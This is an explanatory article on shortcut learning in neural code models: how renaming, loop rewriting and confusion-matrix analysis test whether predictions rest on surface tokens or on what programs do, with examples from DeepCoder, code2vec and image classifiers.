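# Shortcut Learning in Code Models: Testing Whether Predictions Rest on Surface Tokens or on What the Program Does

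## Surface cues and program meaning in source code

A code model is a neural network trained on the text of computer programs. Programmers use code models to complete functions, summarise them and find security holes in them. A model's right answer about a program may be based on what the program does, or on words that usually appear alongside that answer, such as a variable called `total` near the start of a loop. Ordinary test scores rarely show which, because the words and the behaviour mostly go together in ordinary code. To find out, researchers have to change the words while keeping the behaviour the same, or do the reverse.

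### One loop under three sets of names

This short Python function adds up a list of prices:

```python
def sum_prices(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total
```

The text consists of tokens, the smallest units of a programming language: words, numbers, operators and punctuation marks. The fourth line has five of them, `total`, `=`, `total`, `+` and `price`. (Language models cut text a little differently, often splitting a long name like `sum_prices` into pieces, and their designers call those pieces tokens too.)

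Some tokens are part of Python itself, including control-flow keywords, which are reserved words such as `for`, `while` and `if` that govern which statements run and how often. The programmer chose the others, `sum_prices`, `prices`, `price` and `total`, which are called identifiers. Identifiers make up about a third of the tokens and about two thirds of the characters in large open-source projects, according to earlier work cited by Avidan and Feitelson in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*.

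What the program does when it runs is its semantics: its operations, its flow of data and control, and its outputs. Given the list 3, 5, 2, the function returns 10. It also returns 10 in this version:

```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1
```

And in this one:

```python
def find_largest(scores):
    largest = 0
    for score in scores:
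        largest = largest + score
    return largest
```

Both versions come from consistent renaming, which replaces a name and every reference to it. The placeholders `var0` and `var1` are anonymous names that describe nothing. `find_largest` and `largest` are misleading names, real words that suggest a behaviour the program does not have. Consistent renaming does not change what a Python program does, with a few exceptions. For example, a program that uses a text string to look up one of its own functions by name will break if the function is renamed. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases from its renaming experiments.

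Now keep the original names and change only the fourth line, the update statement, which sets the running value on each pass:

```python
        total = max(total, price)
```

For prices above zero, the function now keeps the largest one, so 3, 5, 2 gives 5. Nearly all the text is the same, but the function does something different. In *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) point out that swapping two arguments of a function can change a program drastically, while a reader of English can usually understand a sentence despite a mistake. Their survey also lists features that don't affect what a program does, including names, formatting and the order of methods (though indentation does matter in Python). A surface cue is a feature like these, which can change while the program's behaviour stays the same.

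### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmark but fails when the test conditions change. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany, appeared to do sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's involuntary movements. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not.

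The paper's example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network classifies new pictures with the same arrangement very well, but its accuracy falls to chance when the experimenters move the shapes around, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network cannot determine from those pictures alone which rule people intended.

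Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets by how widely they work. Among rules that fit the training examples, those that fail on new examples from the same source are cases of overfitting. Shortcuts work on new examples from the same source but fail when the source changes, while other rules keep working. The usual practice of holding back a random part of the data for testing therefore detects overfitting but not shortcuts.

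The intended rule is easier to establish for code than for pictures, where it depends on what people want. If the question is what a loop computes, anyone can run the loop to find out.

### A thousand loops

Suppose a model must classify 1,000 loops by whether they sum their values or keep the largest, with 500 of each. The name `total` appears near `for` in 450 of the summing loops. It also appears there in 50 of the others, perhaps because someone copied a summing loop and changed one line.

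A rule could check only for that pair of words, answering "sum" if they are present and "largest" if not. It would classify 450 summing loops and 450 of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. It would also score about 90% on a random sample of held-out loops.

Renaming every variable to a placeholder removes `total`, so the rule predicts "largest" for all 1,000 loops and is right for 500 of them, or 50%. Swapping names between the two groups instead gives each summing loop the names from a loop that keeps the largest value, and vice versa. `total` then appears in 50 summing loops and 450 of the others, so the rule is right for 50 loops in each group, or 10% overall. A rule based on the update statement is 100% accurate before and after both changes.

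The fall to 10% is better evidence than the fall to 50% that a model relies on names. A model may drop to 50% because it handles odd-looking text badly, but a drop to 10% means it systematically gives the wrong answers that the names suggest.

How strongly `total` goes with summing can be put as a number. Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent, and takes the logarithm. The pair of words occurs in a summing loop with probability 0.45. It occurs at all with probability 0.5, and half of the loops are sums, so:

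log₂(0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5)) = log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits

The highest possible value here is 1 bit, for a word that occurred only in summing loops, so 0.85 bits is a strong association. But the calculation uses only counts of words and labels, so the value is the same whether a model later trained on these loops checks for `total` or reads the update statement. A high value shows only that a model could use the cue.

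### Why names are not spurious by default

Those 0.85 bits are already a defect in the data by one strict standard. *Competency Problems* (2021), a paper on language datasets, assumes that no single feature should carry any information about the label, so every simple correlation between a word and an answer is spurious. Under that assumption, the probability of "sum" given `total` should be 0.5, but it is 0.9. The assumption is reasonable for a dataset meant to test reading, but it is much too strict for code, because programmers choose names to tell other people what the code does.

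Allamanis and colleagues' naturalness hypothesis holds that software is "a form of human communication", and that large collections of it therefore have statistical patterns like those of ordinary language, which tools can exploit. In their account, source code has two audiences, the computer that runs it and the people who read it. Names help people a great deal, but the computer needs them only to distinguish one variable from another.

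Experiments partly support this. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) asked 88 Java developers to find faults in 27-line snippets. One snippet converts names from underscore style to camel case, and its faulty line calls a function that lowercases the first letter instead of capitalizing it. Some developers saw a method called `camelcase` with a parameter `input`, while others saw `convertUnderScoreToCamelCase` with a parameter `underScore`. Developers found such faults about 14% faster with the longer, more descriptive names. The advantage disappeared for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which developers can spot without understanding the code. It was clear only among the more experienced developers, so descriptive names seem to help most those who know what to expect from them.

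However, names help only if they are good. Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six methods from widely used Java libraries do, with either the original variable names or single letters in their place. Three of the six methods showed no significant difference between the groups, which the researchers attributed to poor or even misleading names already in the library code.

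When a snippet calls `send_invoice(customer)` but the function's body is in another file, the name is a reader's only evidence of what the function does. Shen and colleagues therefore do not expect people or models to ignore names. They ask what happens to a conclusion when a useful cue conflicts with the rest of the evidence. Le, Pham and colleagues found in *When Names Disappear* (2025) that large language models, including GPT-4o, rely on names and lose accuracy without them, even when predicting a program's output. In Shen and colleagues' view, `total` is a surface cue in every loop where it occurs, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model keeps following it even though it no longer matches the update statement.

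### Why some cues win

In the thousand loops, the update statement predicts the label correctly every time, and the name does so nine times in ten. A learner optimized only for accuracy would rely on the update statement. Neural networks often do not, and Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) give a reason in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish how well a cue predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

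To vary these independently they built artificial data in which each example contains two hidden quantities. The core cue indicates the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut cue does so less often. The experimenters then made the shortcut cue easier to pick up by multiplying its signal. Since the two cues are correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they measured how much more a trained network relied on it than the ideal classifier did:

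bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

Networks relied too much on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its signal was 64 times as strong as the core signal, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. Hermann and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that wide two-layer networks have this bias if their units are the common rectified kind, but not if they are linear. In an image test, the network ResNet-18 favoured whichever coloured shape covered more pixels, even when the smaller shape was more predictive.

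None of these experiments used code, but one way to strengthen a signal in their scheme is to repeat it, and in the five-line function above `total` occurs four times and the plus sign once. Reading the name takes a single token, while reading the update statement requires detecting that the same variable is on both sides of the equals sign and that something is added to it on the right. The name is very likely the easier of the two to read.

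Ease can decide the matter by itself when two cues predict equally well. Researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B, meaning that they trained it further, to tell Spanish code from English prose. Either property, the language or the presence of code, separates the two classes perfectly. They then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, where the two properties give opposite answers, and it sorted by language. They ran 1,326 contests of this kind among 37 features of text and gave each feature a single number, its strength, so that:

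lean towards feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The lean is measured on a log-odds scale, and the numbers work much like chess ratings. When the researchers fitted the strengths to all pairs but one, the strengths correctly predicted the winner of the omitted pair 92.4% of the time. Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

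The ranking depended on the learner, though. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, and the feature strengths measured with probes correlated only weakly with those measured with fine-tuning. Naming the desired feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but hardly affected the probe. For some pairs of features, reversing their correlation in the training data changed which one the learner relied on. How easily a cue such as `total` is learned therefore has no fixed value and has to be measured on the model in question. The 37 features were also mostly about style and content in prose, which are very different from what a loop computes.

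### A test with two sides

A model's confidence does not always reveal a shortcut, because a model that relies on one can still be well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In the example of the thousand loops, the name rule is right on 90% of the original loops, so it is perfectly calibrated on them if it gives every answer with 90% confidence. After the names are swapped between the two groups, its confidence is still 90%, but only 10% of its answers are right.

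Bihani and Rayz, in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this in five older language models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and BART), which they fine-tuned on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as resting on a shortcut if the three words that contributed most to it were also among the words most strongly tied to that label in the data. Overall, BERT and RoBERTa relied more on such words and appeared better calibrated, while DeBERTa and BART relied on them less and appeared worse calibrated. On a news-sorting task, 97% of BERT's predictions met the definition, and its average calibration error was only 0.01. The pattern did not hold on every task. When BERT sorted questions by type, the share was again 97%, but the error was 0.39. The definition is also broad, since it would count "awesome" as a shortcut to calling a review positive. Neither problem changes the general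 point that good calibration does not show how a model arrived at its answers, because calibration only compares confidence with accuracy on the test data.

A better test is to edit the program and compare the model's answers before and after. The answer should stay the same if the edit preserves the program's meaning, as consistent renaming does. The test also needs edits that change the correct answer, such as replacing `total + price` with `max(total, price)`, and the model's answer should change to match.

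*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines a change to a program as semantics-preserving if, on every possible input, the old and new programs return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same visible effects on the outside world, and either both halt or both run forever. Nobody can try every input, so in practice the check is whether both versions get the same result on each of a project's tests. This check is weaker because the versions may still differ in behavior the tests don't cover.

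Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way whose effect on the correct output is known, then compares the model's outputs before and after. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a systematic review, found that the vast majority of studies use only changes that preserve the program's meaning. A model can pass such tests even if it also ignores changes that should alter its answer. Geirhos and colleagues call this fault excessive invariance, and describe image models whose answers stay the same when almost everything a person would use to recognize what is in the image has changed.

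Three rules for the thousand loops show why both halves matter. The last column covers the case where an experimenter changes every summing update into one that keeps the largest value, and vice versa, without changing any names.

| Rule | Right on the original loops | Same answer after anonymous renaming | New answer after the update statement changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for `total` near `for` | 90% | 50% | 0% |
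| Always answers "sum" | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads the update statement | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rule that always answers "sum" is perfectly stable, even though its answer doesn't depend on the program. Scoring programs in pairs reveals this flaw. *VISION* (2025), a paper on detecting vulnerable code, uses pairs of nearly identical functions with opposite labels and measures how well a model distinguishes the two. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the "sum" rule and the name rule both score zero, although each would get half of the individual functions right.

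Passing both halves does not prove that a model's predictions rest on what the program does. A rule that only checks for a plus sign would match the bottom row of the table, provided the loops contain no other plus signs. That rule would fail if the loops that keep the largest value also had a counter with `i = i + 1`. Each test rules out the shortcuts that its changes disrupt, and the experimenter has to think of the others.

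### Present, used, needed

Arguments about shortcuts often conflate three questions: whether a cue is present in the data, whether a given model uses it, and whether the model needs it.

Researchers can check whether a dataset contains surface cues by counting how often words occur with each label, or by training a surface baseline, a simple classifier that sees only words or character sequences. A famous example comes from natural language inference, where the task is to say whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a classifier performed well when it saw only the hypothesis, on data where always guessing the most common label scores about 35%. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label, for instance by adding "not" when they needed a contradiction. A model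 could therefore do well on the data without the intended skill, though a particular model might still have it.

Testing whether a model uses a cue requires an intervention. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) began with ten cues, each associated with one label in MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. For each cue, GPT-4o made small edits that removed it while preserving the relation between the two sentences in an example. A program confirmed that the cue was gone, and another language model checked that the relation still held. The researchers then measured how much the edit changed a classifier's probability for the associated label. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, though both were trained on the same data.

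The cue that paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis passed for neither. Its odds ratio was 10.01, so the odds of the associated label were about ten times higher with the cue than without it. The odds ratio for `total` in the thousand loops is 81, but that would not show whether a model's predictions rest on the token either.

A model may use a cue without needing it. For example, a model that weighs the name `total` together with the update statement might become less confident when the name is deleted but still answer correctly. This distinction affects how to read another result of Ravuru and Srivastava. In film reviews, words of praise and blame were strongly associated with the labels, but none of the cues they could test passed for BERT, 0 of 5 in one collection and 0 of 8 in another. They take this as the correct outcome, since such words are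 what the task is about. But an edit that removes one word of praise and keeps the review favourable must leave or add other favourable wording, so the prediction of a classifier that relies entirely on such words would barely change. The zeros therefore show that BERT did not need those particular words, but they are weaker evidence that it did not use them.

Experimenters who rename identifiers in code also have to check that the remaining code contains enough information for the right answer. Renaming `total` in the summing loop leaves that information intact. But if the body of `send_invoice` isn't shown, renaming the function removes the information needed to answer, so a model's failure doesn't show that it relied on a shortcut.

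## Block patterns in the confusion matrix of DeepCoder

A model's mistakes on unedited programs give some evidence about what its predictions depend on. If a model mistakes summing programs for counting programs far more often than for anything else, the two classes must share something that affects its predictions. They could share a word such as `for`, or they could do nearly the same thing. DeepCoder, a 2016 system that finds short programs, is a useful case because its neural network never receives any program text, yet its errors still fall into groups.

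### Sorting errors into blocks

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on checking the labels that language models give to documents, defines each entry as a count:

M(a, b) = number of examples with true class a and predicted class b

Correct predictions are on the diagonal, where a and b are the same. Every other cell counts one kind of mistake.

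Suppose a model sorts 400 programs into four classes of 100 each. The programs count the items in a list, find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, search a list for a value, or sum a list. With the classes in alphabetical order, the invented results look like this:

| True class | count | GCD | search | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count | 70 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| GCD | 3 | 70 | 24 | 3 |
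| search | 3 | 24 | 70 | 3 |
| sum | 24 | 3 | 3 | 70 |

Putting sum next to count gives the same numbers a different look:

| True class | sum | count | search | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 70 | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| count | 24 | 70 | 3 | 3 |
| search | 3 | 3 | 70 | 24 |
| GCD | 3 | 3 | 24 | 70 |

The large numbers now form two squares along the diagonal, which is a block pattern. The rows and columns have to be in the same order, or the correct predictions would no longer lie on the diagonal.

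The share of all errors that fall inside the blocks measures the strength of the pattern. Each of the four rows has 30 errors, 24 of them in the partner class, so the share is 96 / 120 = 0.80. Only one of the three wrong classes in each row is the partner, so evenly spread errors would give a share of one third.

Anyone can order four classes by eye, but larger matrices need a seriation algorithm, which looks for an order that puts similar rows and columns next to each other. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) describe a tool that offers several such algorithms, and they study image classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. After reordering, two blocks contained more than 98% of the errors. One block held natural objects such as plants and animals, and the other artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If the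 blocks were equal in size, only about half of randomly scattered errors would fall inside them. Each block contained smaller blocks, down to groups such as breeds of dog.

These networks were trained on 1,000 separate class names, with no information about which classes belonged together, so the grouping came from the pictures and from what the networks learned to detect in them. Alsallakh and colleagues call errors outside the blocks "block outliers" and recommend looking at them individually, since a confusion between unrelated classes often has an unusual cause, such as a wrong label.

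### What DeepCoder's network receives

Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, set out to find a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Their programs are in a small language made for the purpose, where each line applies one instruction to a number or a list. One of their examples keeps the negative numbers in a list, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the order:

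```
a ← [int]
b ← FILTER (<0) a
c ← MAP (*4) b
d ← SORT c
e ← REVERSE d
```

Given the list −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11, the program returns −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. Someone who saw only these two lists could guess much of the program, because the outputs are all negative, all multiples of four, and in decreasing order.

DeepCoder's network learns to make such guesses. It gives a probability for each of 34 instructions (counting parts such as `(*4)` separately), and a conventional search program then tries the most likely instructions first. With one search method, the time limit needed to solve 60% of a set of three-instruction problems fell from 861 to 27 milliseconds. The search checks each candidate program against the examples, so a bad prediction slows the search but cannot make it accept a program that fails them.

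Words cannot cause the network's errors, because its input contains no instruction names, variable names or other program text. For each test program, the network receives five pairs of inputs and outputs. It turns every integer into a learned vector of 20 numbers, adds a code for whether each input or output is a single number or a list, and passes the result through three hidden layers. It then averages the results for the five pairs and computes the 34 probabilities. The program's instructions are used only as the correct answers during training.

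A program usually contains several instructions, so an ordinary confusion matrix, with one true class per example, does not fit. Balog and colleagues use a conditional version:

C(i, j) = average predicted probability of j, over test programs that contain i and lack j

For example, suppose three test programs contain `HEAD`, which returns the first item of a list. One of them also contains `MAXIMUM`, so it does not count toward the entry for `HEAD` and `MAXIMUM`. If the network gives `MAXIMUM` probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 for the other two, the entry is their average, 0.4. All the entries measure false alarms, so a perfect network would have a matrix of zeros.

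### The groups in DeepCoder's errors

Balog and colleagues reordered the matrix to look for blocks and found several, though they call the results somewhat noisy. The largest block consists of `HEAD`, `LAST`, `ACCESS`, `MINIMUM` and `MAXIMUM`, which all return one item from a list. The network also tended to confuse addition with subtraction, adding one with subtracting one, and division by two, three and four with one another. When a program squared its numbers, the network often predicted multiplication as well, presumably because both can produce large values.

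These instructions have similar effects on the data, and in some programs the effects are identical. Consider this one, where `TAKE` keeps as many items from the start of a list as its first argument specifies:

```
a ← [int]
b ← SORT a
c ← HEAD b
d ← TAKE c b
```

The first item of a sorted list is also its smallest, so replacing `HEAD` with `MINIMUM` gives the same output for every possible list. For the input `[3, 5, 2, 7]`, both versions return `[2, 3]`. No number of examples could show the network which of the two instructions the program contains.

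Similar behaviour can explain the blocks in DeepCoder's confusion matrix, but shared words cannot, because the network has no access to words. A block pattern in another model's errors is therefore not enough to show that the model relies on surface cues, even if the classes in each block share a keyword.

Some of the errors form vertical stripes rather than blocks. The network predicted certain common instructions too often, whatever the program contained. These included `FILTER`, `ZIPWITH` (which combines two lists item by item) and the tests for odd and even numbers. Each makes a stripe because its column is high in every row, which usually reflects how common the instruction is. If two over-predicted instructions are next to each other in the matrix, the cells where their rows and columns cross can look like a small block, so it's worth checking whether the columns are just as high in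 other rows.

DeepCoder's network could also have learned a shortcut that involves no words. To generate examples, Balog and colleagues limited the output values to a fixed range and worked backwards to find which inputs each program could accept. If outputs must stay between −256 and 255, a program that squares its input can only receive numbers from −15 to 15. The network could then use small inputs as a clue to squaring, without using the outputs at all. The confusion matrix cannot rule this out. Training a classifier on the inputs alone could show how strong the clue is, much as the hypothesis-only classifier did for natural language inference.

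### Rewriting `for` as `while`

The blocks among the four invented classes are harder to explain than DeepCoder's, because the model that predicts these classes reads program text. If programmers usually write sum and count with `for`, and search and GCD with `while`, the blocks could come from the keywords. They could also come from behaviour, since sum and count both go through a whole list and update a running value, and search and GCD both repeat a step until some condition is met.

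To separate the two, an experimenter can rewrite every `for` loop as an equivalent `while` loop. In the language C, the loop

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { total += a[i]; }
```

becomes

```c
i = 0;
while (i < n) { total += a[i]; i++; }
```

The `for` and `while` versions usually do the same thing, but they can differ if the body contains `continue`, which jumps to the next pass. The `for` version still increases `i`, but the `while` version skips that step and may never stop. The experimenter therefore has to run both versions and compare the results.

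The 100 sum programs might then give any of these rows:

| Sum programs | sum | count | search | GCD | Total in the other block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 70 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After, if the keyword decides | 3 | 3 | 47 | 47 | 94 |
| After, if the keyword has no effect | 70 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After, if the new text only disrupts the model | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

If nearly all the sum programs move to the other block, the model is classifying them by the keyword. If the row stays the same, similar behaviour is the better explanation, although sum and count programs may share other words, such as `total`, that the rewriting doesn't change. Renaming the variables would test whether the model relies on those words.

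As with the thousand loops, a fall in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. In the last row, accuracy drops from 70% to 25%, but the errors are no more likely to fall in the classes associated with `while`. For less extreme results, the experimenter can run a control by making another meaning-preserving change of about the same size, such as swapping two independent statements, and checking whether it changes the predicted class of as many programs.

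Even if all the rewritten programs move to the other block, the keyword may not be the cause, because the rewriting also puts the counter on separate lines. Changing `while` to `for` in C is a cleaner test. A GCD program's `while (b != 0)` can become `for (; b != 0; )`, which changes only the keyword and adds two semicolons. `continue` also behaves the same in both versions, since there is no counter step to skip. If the model then classifies the GCD programs as sum or count, the loop's layout is very unlikely to be the reason.

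The original programs can also provide some evidence before any are rewritten. Programmers usually, but not always, write sums with `for`, so a few of the original sum programs will have a `while` loop. If those are the six that the model put in the other block, it is much more likely that the model relies on the keyword. This evidence is weaker than the result of editing the programs, because people who choose `while` for a sum may write differently in other ways too.

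Real models have failed this kind of test. In *Testing Neural Program Analyzers*, Rabin, Wang and Alipour (2019) tested code2vec, a network that suggests a name for a method from its body, on two versions of a Java method that checks whether a number is prime. code2vec suggested `isPrime` for the version with a `for` loop. It suggested `skip` for the version with a `while` loop, and `isPrime` was not among its top five suggestions. This single example from an online demonstration shows that the type of loop can change the suggested name, but not how often it does.

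A larger study followed. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, trained code2vec and two other networks, code2seq and GGNN, on three sets of Java programs each. They then applied six meaning-preserving changes, including the exchange of `for` and `while`, and measured how often the predicted name changed:

prediction change = 100 × (rewritten programs with a new prediction) / (all rewritten programs)

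All the networks were sensitive to such changes, but GGNN, whose input includes data-flow and control-flow links, was generally more stable than the two that receive only the program's grammatical structure. The measure counts every new prediction equally, whether it is a near-synonym or belongs to a different group. In the invented example, it could give a similar value when the sum programs move to the `while` block and when they scatter over all four classes. Confusion matrices from before and after the change would show the difference between these two cases.

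Alsallakh and colleagues made such a comparison with images by removing the colour from the test photographs and running the image classifier GoogLeNet again. Its performance fell by 60 percentage points on fruit and 43 on vegetables, and it mistook many of them for things outside the food group, such as tableware, fungi and fishes. Performance on wheeled vehicles fell by only 3 points, because the training images showed vehicles in many colours. Colour had helped to keep the errors for fruit within the food group. That alone doesn't make it a shortcut, because the colour of a strawberry is a good clue to what it is.

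The same caution applies to keywords. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tests whether large language models can identify errors in programs when the experimenters disguise the keywords. Accuracy fell more for a `break` or `continue` outside a loop than for division by zero or the use of an undeclared variable. The uneven fall shows which error classes depend on keywords. The `break` and `continue` classes should depend on them, because nobody can recognise a misplaced `break` without knowing which word means `break`.

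### Four possible causes of a block

Shared keywords and similar behaviour are not the only ways to get a block. The labels may overlap, or the experimenter may have found the pattern by trying many orders. Each cause needs its own check:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Shared words or layout | Change them while preserving behaviour, and compare the confusion matrix with a word-overlap matrix |
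| Similar behaviour | Run the programs and compare what they do, and see whether the block survives the rewriting |
| Overlapping labels | Read some of the misclassified programs alongside the definitions of the classes |
| An order chosen after the fact | Fix the groups first, then measure the within-block share on new programs |

Choosing the order of the classes after seeing the matrix can make random errors look like blocks. Four classes can form two pairs in three ways, and every error falls inside the blocks of exactly one of these pairings, so the best pairing always contains at least a third of the errors. If there are only 12 errors and they fall at random, the best pairing contains 48% of them on average. With 120 random errors the figure is about 38%, so the 0.80 in the example is far too high to come from the choice of order. But ten classes can form five pairs in 945 ways, and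 a search through those will find an apparent pattern when there is very little data.

Balog and colleagues ordered the instructions to bring out blocks, and some of the 34 instructions occur in few test programs. They print the number of programs in each cell, so readers can see which averages are less reliable. The groups also make sense without the matrix, since anyone who read the list of instructions could have put `HEAD` with `LAST`. The image study has a firmer check, because Alsallakh and colleagues found the same grouping when they ordered the classes by WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns into a hierarchy and whose compilers had never seen the classifiers' errors.

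Another safeguard is a fixed rule for forming groups. *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (Tzach, Gross and colleagues, 2025) studied a small version of the language model BERT that filled in hidden words from Wikipedia. It linked two words if the model confused each for the other at a rate above 5% of its correct predictions, and put words in the same cluster if they were linked directly or through other words. The twelve months and the ordinal numbers up to 22nd each formed a cluster. Most of the clusters contained words with similar meanings or uses, but "can" joined the months because "may" is both a month and a verb. So a group formed mostly by similar meaning can also include a word because of a shared spelling.

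### Labels that overlap

Sometimes an answer marked wrong is as good as the official label. The 1,000 image classes include both "missile" and "projectile, missile", and both "coffee mug" and "cup". Alsallakh and colleagues found such problems in about 5% of the classes. In the invented example, a program that counts the even numbers in a list by adding 1 for each of them could reasonably belong to sum or to count. If many programs are like that, the block between the two classes is due more to overlapping labels than to the model's mistakes.

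*When F1 Is Not Enough* recommends reading five documents for each common confusion at first, and up to ten if the cause is unclear. The reader compares each document with the written class definitions to decide whether the model's answer or the official label is wrong.

Reading the misclassified programs does not always reveal why a model mislabelled them. In *PyMETA* (2026), a benchmark of faulty student programs, GPT-4o often gave the label "logic error" to programs that could not run because of a syntax error. The instructions reserved that label for programs with no other kind of error. In many of these programs, the student's intent was still easy to see. GPT-4o may have ignored the instruction, missed the syntax error, or had a general bias towards the "logic error" label. *PyMETA* does not determine which.

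*DRAGON* (Balla, Zacchiroli and colleagues, 2026) examines overlapping labels quantitatively. Its classifier assigns topics such as "database" or "game" to whole software projects, using only the project's name, up to 50 of its file and folder names, and the README file if there is one. The confusion matrix for the 30 most common topics shows many errors between related topics. For instance, the classifier often labelled web applications as websites or servers, and it put 487 projects on video game development under "game".

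DRAGON's classifier is given names and descriptions but no results from running a program, while DeepCoder's network is given those results but no names. Both confuse related classes, so we cannot tell which kind of information a model uses just from the presence of groups of confused classes.

To measure the overlap, Balla and colleagues used a language model to turn each topic's name into a vector, and calculated how similar the vectors were. Topics with similar names were more often confused, but the correlation was 0.34, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the counts. They also estimate that 14% to 16.4% of the apparent errors are near-synonyms, if every pair with a similarity above 0.5 counts as one. That threshold is questionable, because "front end" and "back end" score 0.76 even though they are different halves of an application, while "video game development" and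 "game" score 0.48 and are excluded.

### Comparing errors with shared words

The same method can test for the effect of shared words if the experimenter measures similarity from the programs' text instead of the class names. For each pair of classes, the experimenter divides the number of distinct tokens that occur in both by the number that occur in either. This gives a word-overlap matrix with the same rows and columns as the confusion matrix. A strong correlation between the two matrices would suggest that shared words contribute to the errors.

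Four classes are too few to judge a correlation between overlap and errors. Suppose the overlap is 0.6 within each pair of the invented classes and 0.2 between classes from different pairs. The correlation with the errors is a perfect 1, because both matrices have one high value and one low value in the same places. Shuffling the class names in one matrix is a safe way to check how often a correlation this high occurs by chance. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 keep the same pairs together, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in three.

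A measure of behaviour might also match the blocks perfectly. For example, the values that variables take as each program runs might be similar for sum and count, and for search and GCD. More data on these four classes would not show whether the keyword or the behaviour causes the confusions, because both group the classes the same way. The experimenter could instead add a fifth class of programs that multiply all the items of a list together using a `while` loop. These programs behave much like sums but share a keyword with search and GCD. Behaviour is the more likely cause if the model confuses them with sums, and the keyword is more likely if it confuses them with search and GCD.

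*Automating Program Structure Classification* (Crichton, Sampaio and Hanrahan, 2021) gives an example of confusion by layout. It classified student solutions to the Rainfall problem, a standard exercise in which students average a list of rainfall readings and leave out the invalid ones. The three classes were different ways to organise the solution. "Clean First" removes the invalid readings and then adds and counts the rest, "Clean Multiple" removes them separately while adding and while counting, and "Single Loop" does everything in one pass. Correct solutions of all three kinds return the same average, so the classes cannot be distinguished by their outputs.

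One of the classifiers finds the most similar program in the training data and copies its label. It measures similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, into the other's. Trained on 108 OCaml programs, it was right 91% of the time. It most often mistook Clean Multiple for Clean First. When it got a Single Loop program wrong, it almost always labeled the program Clean Multiple, but it seldom made the reverse error.

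This classifier has the advantage that anyone can look up the program it copied from. In one case, both programs had two helper functions that were laid out similarly but did different jobs. Crichton and colleagues found that incidental similarities of this kind caused most of the errors. They had erased all variable names beforehand, so names could not have caused the errors, and a test that only renamed variables would have missed the problem. A recurrent neural network trained on the same task made similar confusions, but there was no matching program to inspect, so the cause of its errors is less certain.

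### How far symbol counts go

The overlap matrix describes a model's errors, but surface cues may also explain its correct answers. A baseline that uses only surface cues can show how many answers those cues are enough to get right. *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing* (Mou, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used test in which a model must tell which of 104 programming problems a student's C program solves. The test has 500 programs for each problem, and random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

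The simplest baselines from Mou and colleagues count the symbols in a program's syntax tree. There are 44 kinds of symbol, such as `For`, `While` and `ID`, which stands for any identifier. The counts therefore contain no names and no information about statement order. Other baselines count small pieces of the tree, each consisting of a symbol and those directly below it. Mou and colleagues gave both kinds of count to three classifiers: a support vector machine limited to straight boundaries between classes, one that allows curved boundaries, and an ordinary neural network.

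| Input | Straight boundaries | Curved boundaries | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of symbols | 52.0% | 83.9% | 76.0% |
| Counts of small pieces of the tree | 72.5% | 88.2% | 89.7% |

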